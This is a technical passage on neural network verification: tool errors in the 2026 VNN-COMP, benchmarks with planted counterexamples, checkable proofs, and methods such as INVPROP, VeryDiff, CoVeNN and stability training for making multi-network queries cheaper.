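#### Where the wrong answers occurred in 2026

Agate had 955 wrong answers in the 2026 regular track. Its developer attributes the invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug, which he has since fixed. The other tools had 180 between them:

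| Tool | Wrong answers | Where most of them occurred |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 in SafeNLP |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 in SafeNLP |
| SuperSimple | 14 | all in SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 in dist-shift |
| SobolBox | 2 | both in cGAN |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |

Only 10 of the 180 wrong answers came from the six benchmarks with networks in series: ACT gave seven in dist-shift, SobolBox two in cGAN and nnenum one in cersyve. Most of the 180 came from SafeNLP, whose classifier has a single hidden layer. The competition therefore provides no evidence that putting networks in series leads to more wrong answers, although its series are short and few of its queries are likely to be decided by a margin as small as a rounding error.

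The totals also combine invalid counterexamples, which waste some of the user's time, with false proofs, which can lead someone to deploy an unsafe system.

### Planted counterexamples

The competition can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. In 2026 ACT reported that all 200 queries on small image transformers hold, while the next best tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 123. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received full points. Its answers may be correct, but the benchmark cannot confirm this, because its proposers had already removed the queries on which an attack succeeded. In 2023 Marabou reported proofs for every query in the same benchmark, but the organisers later found the result unsound because of problems with an external solver that Marabou called.

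Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, built queries whose answer is known in advance because the networks contain planted counterexamples. They start from an image with a correct label and proceed as follows:

1. Choose a random point within the allowed pixel changes and a random wrong label for it.
2. Train the network to give the wrong label at that point, but with only a small lead over the correct one. A large lead made the point easier for attacks to find.
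3. At the same time, train the network to resist attacks everywhere else. This step uses the attacks from several recent rounds of training, because training only on the latest ones struggled to converge.
4. Discard the image if a stronger attack still finds a counterexample, or if the planted point didn't become one.

A benchmark of 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples exposed bugs in the verifiers α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Half of its images have no planted counterexample, so a developer cannot assume that every property fails.

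The 2026 competition included a version with 60 queries. SuperSimple's gradient attack found none of the counterexamples, although it does well on most other benchmarks. α,β-CROWN, whose developers proposed the benchmark, found 45 and gave one wrong answer. Vibecheck found 39 with no errors, while NeuralSAT found 13 and gave eight wrong answers. The attack in the diagnosis above could also miss a hidden counterexample, so a lowest value of 0.35 doesn't rule one out.

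These queries each involve a single network, but a user can plant a simple counterexample in a multi-network query by moving the threshold. In the fictional query, the attack found an image with h(x) = 0.35, so the requirement h(x) > 0.36 is false, and a solver that proves it has a bug. Turning off the solver's own attack for this test forces the solver to rely on its bounds. Passing the test is weak evidence of soundness, but it takes only one extra run and uses the same merged file as the real query.

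### Proofs that another program can check

Ideally, a solver would output a proof that a separate program could check. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced a way to do this for solvers that search by splitting, and implemented it in Marabou. The proof is a tree that mirrors the solver's search. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains that each internal node records a split, and each leaf contains a list of numbers that shows why no counterexample exists in that part of the search.

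The list comes from the Farkas lemma, a result in linear algebra. If a set of linear equations has no solution within given limits on the variables, then some weighted sum of the equations has no solution within those limits either. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) states this for equations written as A·x = 0. The proof is a set of weights w for which wᵀ·A·x is negative for every x within the limits. A solution would make wᵀ·A·x zero, so no solution exists within the limits.

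The toy query from the beginning, with f(x) = ReLU(x) and g(x) = ReLU(x − 1), has a proof with one split and two leaves. A counterexample would need g ≥ 0.5 and f < 0.8.

- If g's ReLU is on, x is at least 1 and f equals x, so f − x = 0. But f is below 0.8, so f − x is below −0.2. The weight is 1.
- If g's ReLU is off, g = 0. But a counterexample needs g ≥ 0.5, so −g is at most −0.5. The weight is −1.

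A checker only has to confirm that the split covers both cases and that each weighted sum is negative. It doesn't have to find the weights or choose the split, so it can be a much simpler program than the solver.

Producing proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average for the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, and checking them was usually much faster than solving the query. Proof size is a bigger obstacle. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that it depends heavily on the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons. A second network makes proofs larger because it adds equations to every leaf and may add many leaves. If a search ended with a billion leaves and each stored 300 numbers of 8 bytes, the proof would take 2.4 terabytes.

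The checker can also have bugs. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* points out that Marabou's checker is part of Marabou, and suggests writing one in a functional programming language, where it is possible to verify the checker itself. Zhou and colleagues object that proof production is tied to a particular solver and so cannot test most others. The organisers of VNN-COMP list mandatory proofs as a long-term goal.

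Even a perfect proof checker confirms only the solver's answer to the query it received. It cannot detect a mistake made in merging the networks. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, while the deployed networks round their results.

### Check that some input meets the condition

A correct proof can be useless if no input meets the property's condition. If the detector never fires in the region, "brake whenever the detector fires" holds for any driving network, including one that never brakes. Xie and colleagues believe this happened with all 50 of their proofs.

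After a proof, the user should therefore look for an input in the region that meets the condition. In the fictional query, the photograph itself meets the condition because the detector fires on it. If the user has no such input, they can ask the solver to prove that the detector never fires in the region. A counterexample is the input the user needs, while a proof shows that the original result is empty because no input in the region meets the condition. If the solver times out, the user still does not know whether such an input exists.

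Finding one input that lies in the region and triggers the detector is the minimum check, but that input may be an image of random noise. A better check is to count how many real stop sign photographs, none of them used in training, meet both conditions. If the specification network is an autoencoder, the user can count how many real images have a reconstruction error below the threshold. If only 3 of 200 pass, the proof is valid but covers almost none of the images it was meant for.

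## Making a multi-network query cheaper

A user whose query times out can change how the verifier computes its bounds, which inputs it searches, or the networks themselves. The table lists six remedies, starting with those that change the query least.

| Remedy | What a proof then covers | Published tests |
|---|---|---|
| Use the property's condition to tighten bounds | The original claim | Copies of a controller in series, single networks |
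| Bound the difference between two networks | The original claim | Pairs of similar networks |
| Cut a series and prove a contract for each part | The original claim | Encoders followed by decoders, single networks |
| Narrow the input region | The original claim, for fewer inputs | Controllers over many steps, pairs of networks |
| Train for stable ReLUs | A different network | Single networks |
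| Use a smaller specification network | A different property, unless a second proof links it to the old one | No direct test of the time saved |

### Using the condition to tighten bounds

A counterexample to the stop-sign rule must make the detector fire, so the verifier needs only bounds that hold on images where it fires. Ordinary bound propagation doesn't use this restriction, because it bounds the hidden neurons before it reaches the detector's output. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) introduced INVPROP, which uses a condition on the outputs to tighten the bounds on the input and the hidden layers. α,β-CROWN now includes it.

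In the toy query, x lies between −2 and 2, the detector's score is g(x) = ReLU(x − 1), and the condition is g(x) ≥ 0.5. For any multiplier γ that is not negative, the expression

x + γ(0.5 − g(x))

is at most x wherever the condition holds. Its minimum over the whole range is therefore a valid lower limit for every x that meets the condition. The verifier replaces g(x) with its upper line and chooses γ to make this minimum as high as possible. In the first round the upper line is (x + 2)/4, so the expression becomes (1 − γ/4)x, and γ = 4 gives a lower limit of 0. The verifier then computes a new upper line on the smaller range and repeats.

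| Round | Range of x | Upper line for g | Best γ | New lower limit of x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 to 2 | (x + 2)/4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 to 2 | x/2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 to 2 | x − 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

The first two rounds give the same bounds as the earlier calculation for networks side by side. The third round gives the exact bound, so the driving network's score, f(x) = ReLU(x), is at least 1.5.

INVPROP tightens the bound on a hidden neuron by putting that neuron's pre-activation value in place of x. This probably matters more for image networks. There, a detector's condition may barely narrow the range of any single pixel but may still narrow the range of a neuron in the driving network that responds to the same features. Each layer's bounds depend on later layers as well as earlier ones, so the verifier must go through the layers several times.

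The gains on single networks were modest. With five minutes per query, adding INVPROP to α,β-CROWN raised the number of proofs on four MNIST classifiers from 149 to 154 out of 200. On a simplified YOLO object detector with 167,000 neurons, it raised the number from 48 to 54 out of the 116 queries that the first bounds had not settled. In these robustness queries, the only condition on the outputs is the negation of the property. The stop-sign query also requires the detector to fire, whether the driving network fails by preferring left, right or accelerate to decelerate.

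The gains were much larger on copies of a controller in series. Kotha and colleagues merged a small controller with the equations of motion of a system with two state variables, and joined ten copies to find every state from which the system reaches an obstacle ten steps later. INVPROP computed a region 1.46 times as large as the true one. An earlier tool, ReBreach-LP, computed a region about 4,000 times as large as the true one and took more than twice as long. Repeating the rounds shrank INVPROP's region by a factor of about 10,000.

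Another experiment resembles the detector's half of a stop-sign query. Kotha and colleagues took a small classifier with an extra output for unfamiliar data and bounded the set of inputs it treats as familiar. After splitting the input space into four parts, INVPROP enclosed this set in a region 1.14 times its size within 12 seconds. A mixed integer program that did not split the input space took 1,562 seconds and gave a region 1.47 times the set's size. The experiment did not include a second network to verify, and its input space was tiny compared with an image's.

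The work of refining every layer grows quadratically with network depth, so Kotha and colleagues refined only the last two hidden layers of YOLO. In a side-by-side query, each refined bound in the driving network would also require a pass through the whole detector. Kaulen and colleagues describe a related step in CORA, which repeatedly encloses the set of unsafe inputs. Clip-and-Verify does something similar during branch and bound.

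This remedy removes only inputs that cannot be counterexamples, so a proof still covers the whole original claim. It also gives another way to check whether any input meets the detector's condition. If the verifier applies only that condition and the region becomes empty, the detector never fires on the original region.

### Bounding the difference between similar networks

When a property compares two versions of a network, the verifier can bound their difference directly, an approach called differential verification. *ReluDiff* (2020) introduced it after finding that the single-network tools ReluVal and DeepPoly struggled to prove that two identical networks are the same. *NeuroDiff* (2020) tightened the approximation for compressed networks. VeryDiff, which produced the equivalence results reported earlier, also uses this approach.

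Each neuron in a pair of ReLUs can be always on, always off or unstable, which gives nine combinations. In six of them, the difference between their outputs is a linear function of quantities that VeryDiff has already bounded, so the step adds no further error. If both neurons are unstable, the difference between their outputs lies between zero and the difference between their inputs. Two identical copies therefore keep a difference of exactly zero at every layer.

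The remaining combinations pair an unstable neuron with one that is always on. Suppose retraining adds 0.2 to a neuron's constant, so that its input ranges from 0.1 to 4.2 instead of −0.1 to 4. The old output minus the new one is then between −0.2 and −0.1. Bounding the two outputs separately would give a range of −4.2 to 3.9. VeryDiff adds an error of less than 0.1, because the old neuron's input never goes below −0.1.

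*Revisiting Differential Verification* measures the gain from difference bounds by running VeryDiff with and without them. On pruned MNIST classifiers, VeryDiff proved more than 15 times as many similar-output queries with the bounds. This is better evidence for the method than a comparison between tools, which also differ in other ways. VeryDiff's advantage over NeuroDiff was smaller, with 457 proofs to 410 on MNIST and 169 to 121 on the aircraft networks.

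The method requires networks with equal depth and similar weights, so it cannot handle a query that pairs a driving network with a separately trained detector. Unequal layer widths are less of a problem because VeryDiff can pad the narrower layer with zeros. The speedup may also shrink as ReLU approximations accumulate.

Monotonicity checks are a better fit because both copies have the same weights. Suppose a credit model has ten risk factors scaled from 0 to 1, and a first-layer neuron gives each a weight of 0.5. The check compares two applicants who differ in only one factor, so the neuron's pre-activation values differ by at most 0.5. Separate intervals allow a difference of up to 5, because the value ranges from 0 to 5 for each applicant. VeryDiff assumes that both networks read the same input, but other tools compare several runs of one network.

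A proof by this method covers exactly the claim that the user asked about.

### Cutting a series and proving each part

If a query with networks in series does not fit in GPU memory, the user can split it at an interface and write a contract, which is a condition on the values at that interface. The verifier must then prove that the upstream part always satisfies the contract and that the property holds for every interface value the contract allows. If both proofs succeed, the property holds for the original query. This is called assume-guarantee reasoning.

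The difficulty is finding the contract. Duong, Shriver and colleagues give an example in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* where two values cross the interface. The property in this example, that one output exceeds another, is true.

| Allowed ranges of the two values | Upstream part guarantees them | Property follows downstream |
|---|---|---|
| −5 to 5, and −10 to 10 | Yes | No |
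| −2 to 2, and −4 to 4 | No | Yes |
| −3 to 3, and −5 to 5 | No | Yes |
| −4 to 4, and −7 to 7 | Yes | Yes |

The contract in the first row fails although the whole property holds. Its ranges are valid, but they include pairs of values that the upstream part never produces, and the property can't be proved for some of those pairs. The next two contracts are too tight for the upstream part to guarantee. Duong and colleagues' slides also mark the downstream proof as failing for these two contracts, but it must succeed, since it succeeds on the larger ranges in the last row.

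Their tool, CoVeNN, automates the search for such ranges:

1. Bound the interface values in the usual way, which gives ranges that are valid but often too wide.
2. Use a gradient search to find the smallest and largest values that the upstream part actually produces.
3. Choose ranges between these two and try to prove them.
4. If the proof misses, widen each range by the amount it missed by. In the example, the verifier missed the limits −3 and −5 by 1 and 2, which gives −4 and −7.
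5. Try the downstream proof with the new ranges, and repeat for up to four rounds.

CoVeNN runs an existing verifier on each part. Duong and colleagues tested it on 140 robustness queries, with an hour and 24 GB of GPU memory for each. Sixty of the queries were about variational autoencoders, in which an encoder compresses an image to a small latent layer and a decoder reconstructs the image from that layer. The table gives the number of proofs.

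| Tool | Autoencoders (60) | Image classifiers (80) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 10 |
| NeuralSAT | 3 | 11 |
| CoVeNN without refinement, using NeuralSAT | 3 | 42 |
| CoVeNN using α,β-CROWN | 10 | 49 |
| CoVeNN using NeuralSAT | 44 | 51 |

The autoencoders are the closest match to a multi-network query because the latent layer is a natural interface, although the encoder and decoder were trained together. Refining the contracts raised the number of autoencoder proofs from 3 to 44. On the classifiers, most of the gain came from cutting the network, without refinement. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* attributes the weaker autoencoder results with α,β-CROWN partly to a decoder layer type that several of the tool's optimisations do not support.

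Splitting a query helps mainly by saving memory. Neither verifier alone could solve any query on the larger classifiers, while on smaller ones that fitted in memory, CoVeNN proved no more than NeuralSAT did. If a query fits in memory but times out because its bounds are loose, splitting it could loosen them further. In the taxiing-aircraft study, the stage-by-stage method was less precise.

#### When no set of ranges works

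Some true properties cannot be proved with a contract that gives each interface value its own range. In the earlier example of a box at the interface, with a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x), one such property is that a + b never exceeds 1.5. Even the exact ranges, 0 to 1 for each value, allow a sum of 2, so refining the ranges cannot prove it.

The contract a + b ≤ 1 would work, but CoVeNN uses only ranges. A user can get the same effect by moving the cut past the layer that adds a and b, so that their sum becomes the interface value. When a contract keeps failing, looking for a similar quantity that the downstream network computes first can help.

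#### What the two proofs cover

The upstream and downstream proofs together establish the original claim. CoVeNN returns only "proved" or "unknown", so a search for counterexamples has to run on the uncut query. An upstream proof remains valid when the downstream network changes, so a user who has proved a contract for a camera-image generator needs only a new downstream proof after retraining the controller.

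Networks side by side have no interface, but a region of inputs can serve as the contract between them. In the toy query, that region is x ≥ 1.5. One proof shows that the detector fires only there, and the other shows that the driving network brakes hard enough throughout the region. For images, a few linear limits on the pixels would probably describe the detector's region too loosely for this to work.

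### Narrowing the input region

A smaller input region leaves fewer unstable ReLUs and gives tighter bounds. The fictional query in the previous section allows each pixel to change by up to 0.02. If the solver cannot prove that query, the user can try 0.01, then 0.015 if that succeeds, and report the largest change for which the proof finishes.

When several inputs vary, it is easy to underestimate how much volume a smaller starting region leaves out. CartPole has four state variables, so when CORA shrank each side of the region to 40% of its length, only about 2.6% (0.4⁴) of the original volume remained.

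Splitting the region into boxes still covers all of it. If some boxes remain unproved, the user can publish a list of the proved ones, as Cai and colleagues did for the braking car. A count such as 5,739 of 10,000 boxes proved is more informative than one proof for a small region in the middle.

With a specification network, the user can also narrow the region by making the condition stricter. In the toy query, a required braking score of 1.8 fails at x = 1.6, where the detector's score is 0.6. If the rule applies only when the detector's score reaches 0.8, x must be at least 1.8 and the property holds. The proof then no longer covers stop signs that the detector scores between 0.5 and 0.8. Counting the held-out photographs in that range shows how much coverage the proof loses.

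The confidence threshold for equivalence checks, described earlier, is a restriction of this kind. *Revisiting Differential Verification* explains that equivalence without such a threshold is typically impossible to prove on large regions, because pruning always changes a network's behaviour. With a confidence threshold of 0.99, tracking the difference made VeryDiff up to 677 times faster on the particle-jet queries, and the speedups shrank as the threshold approached 1.

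VeryDiff may cover more inputs than the confidence threshold suggests, because it checks only the lead over each other label that the threshold implies, which is 2.2 for a confidence of 0.9. With two labels, the two conditions are equivalent. With ten labels, an input can have that lead with a confidence of only 0.5, because the probabilities of the other nine labels add up. The proof stays valid, but a proof may fail because of an input that the user didn't mean to include.

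### Training for stable ReLUs

In 2018, Xiao and colleagues added a penalty for unstable ReLUs to the training objective. For a ReLU whose pre-activation value has computed limits ℓ and u, it is

−tanh(1 + u·ℓ).

The product u·ℓ of the upper and lower limits on a ReLU's input is positive if both limits have the same sign and negative if the ReLU is unstable. The penalty is almost −1, its lowest value, for limits of 1 and 3, but 0 for −1 and 1, and 0.995 for −2 and 2. Training therefore pushes both limits to the same side of zero. The limits come from interval arithmetic, which is fast enough to repeat during training and never classifies an unstable ReLU as stable.

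Xiao and colleagues first made the weights sparser so that the solver would have fewer variables to handle. The table shows the effect of each step on an MNIST classifier when every pixel may change by 0.1.

| Training step added | Images proved robust | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 19.00% | 2,970 |
| Penalty on the size of the weights | 82.17% | 22.0 |
| Small weights set to zero | 89.13% | 11.7 |
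| Pruning of some ReLUs | 91.58% | 6.4 |
| Penalty on unstable ReLUs | 94.33% | 0.49 |

The solver had an hour per image in the first row, compared with two minutes in the others, and tried only 100 images there. The sparsity steps gave most of the speedup, and the stability penalty then made verification another 13 times faster. Accuracy on unmodified test images fell slightly over the first four rows, from 99.17% to 98.94%.

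The penalty would probably fail on the large input regions that specification networks tend to involve, because its slope is nearly zero when a ReLU is very unstable. For example, the pre-activation value of the first-layer neuron described earlier ranges from −19.6 to 19.6 when every pixel can take any value. The product of these bounds is −384, where the slope is so small that it rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, so the penalty gives training no gradient to change the neuron. The penalty suits small regions around training images, which is how Xiao and colleagues used it.

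Those experiments covered only single networks. For networks in series, there is better evidence for other kinds of training, such as the robust training that let CORA verify the robot controller much faster.

The proof covers the retrained network, so the user must deploy that network. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* raises this objection to stability training and to methods that edit a network to make its neurons stable. Its tool, VeriStable, leaves the network unchanged.

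Retraining the detector instead doesn't alter the driving network, but it changes the rule, because the new detector fires on different images. The user then needs to measure the detector's accuracy on real stop signs again.

#### Carrying a proof back to the old network

An equivalence proof can sometimes transfer a result from the retrained network to the original. Suppose VeryDiff proves that no output of the new driving network differs from the old one's by ε or more. The lead of "decelerate" over any other command then differs by less than 2ε between the two networks. If the new network always brakes with a lead of at least 2ε (0.1 for ε = 0.05), the old one always brakes too. This works only if retraining changed the weights only a little, and stability training may change them too much.

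### Using a smaller specification network

If the detector contributes many unstable ReLUs, the user can train a smaller one to copy it. The constant-detector test from the previous section gives a rough estimate of how much this could speed up the solver. In the fictional query, replacing the detector with a constant "yes" made the solver 3.2 times faster, so a smaller detector would probably give a smaller speedup.

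If the detector-size experiment proposed earlier showed that each unstable ReLU adds 0.15 doublings to the subproblem count, removing 30 of them would divide the count by about 23. The nearest existing measurement is for the pruning step in the table above, which almost halved the solve time, but that measurement is for the checked network.

The smaller detector g′ changes the property, and the direction of the change matters. If g′ fires on every image on which the original g fires, then

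g fires ⇒ g′ fires, and g′ fires ⇒ f brakes, together give g fires ⇒ f brakes.

The proof with g′ therefore still covers the original rule and may cover extra images. If g′ misses an image on which g fires, the proof does not cover that image, so a smaller detector should err towards firing too often. Lowering its threshold until it fires on every held-out photograph that triggers g is a useful check, but it does not prove that g′ fires whenever g does.

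Proving the first implication is also a two-network query, but it leaves out the driving network and the user has to run it only once per region. If g′ is a pruned copy of g, differential verification can sometimes show that each output of g′ differs from the corresponding output of g by less than ε. Then, whenever g fires, the lead of "yes" over "no" in g′ is above −2ε. If the user proves the stop-sign query for g′ with that lower threshold, the proof also holds for the original detector g. The lower threshold requires the driving network to brake on some images that g rejects, so the property could become false if ε is large.

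Some neurons can be removed without changing the network's outputs. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes a method that cuts the input domain into slices and uses mixed integer programming to find the neurons that are redundant in each. The pruned network for a slice is equivalent to the original on that slice. Removing a ReLU that is always off saves memory and bounding time but doesn't reduce the number of unstable ReLUs. Merging two unstable ReLUs also removes a possible split. For example, ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(2x − 2) can be merged because the second is always twice the first.

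In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues propose a similar division for solvers that output proofs. One proof shows that a simplified network is correct, and a separate proof covers the simplification itself. A user who replaces a detector by hand could likewise keep one record for the stop-sign query and another for the link between the detectors.

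If the user can't prove the link, the smaller detector now defines what counts as a stop sign, and its accuracy limits how useful the proof is.
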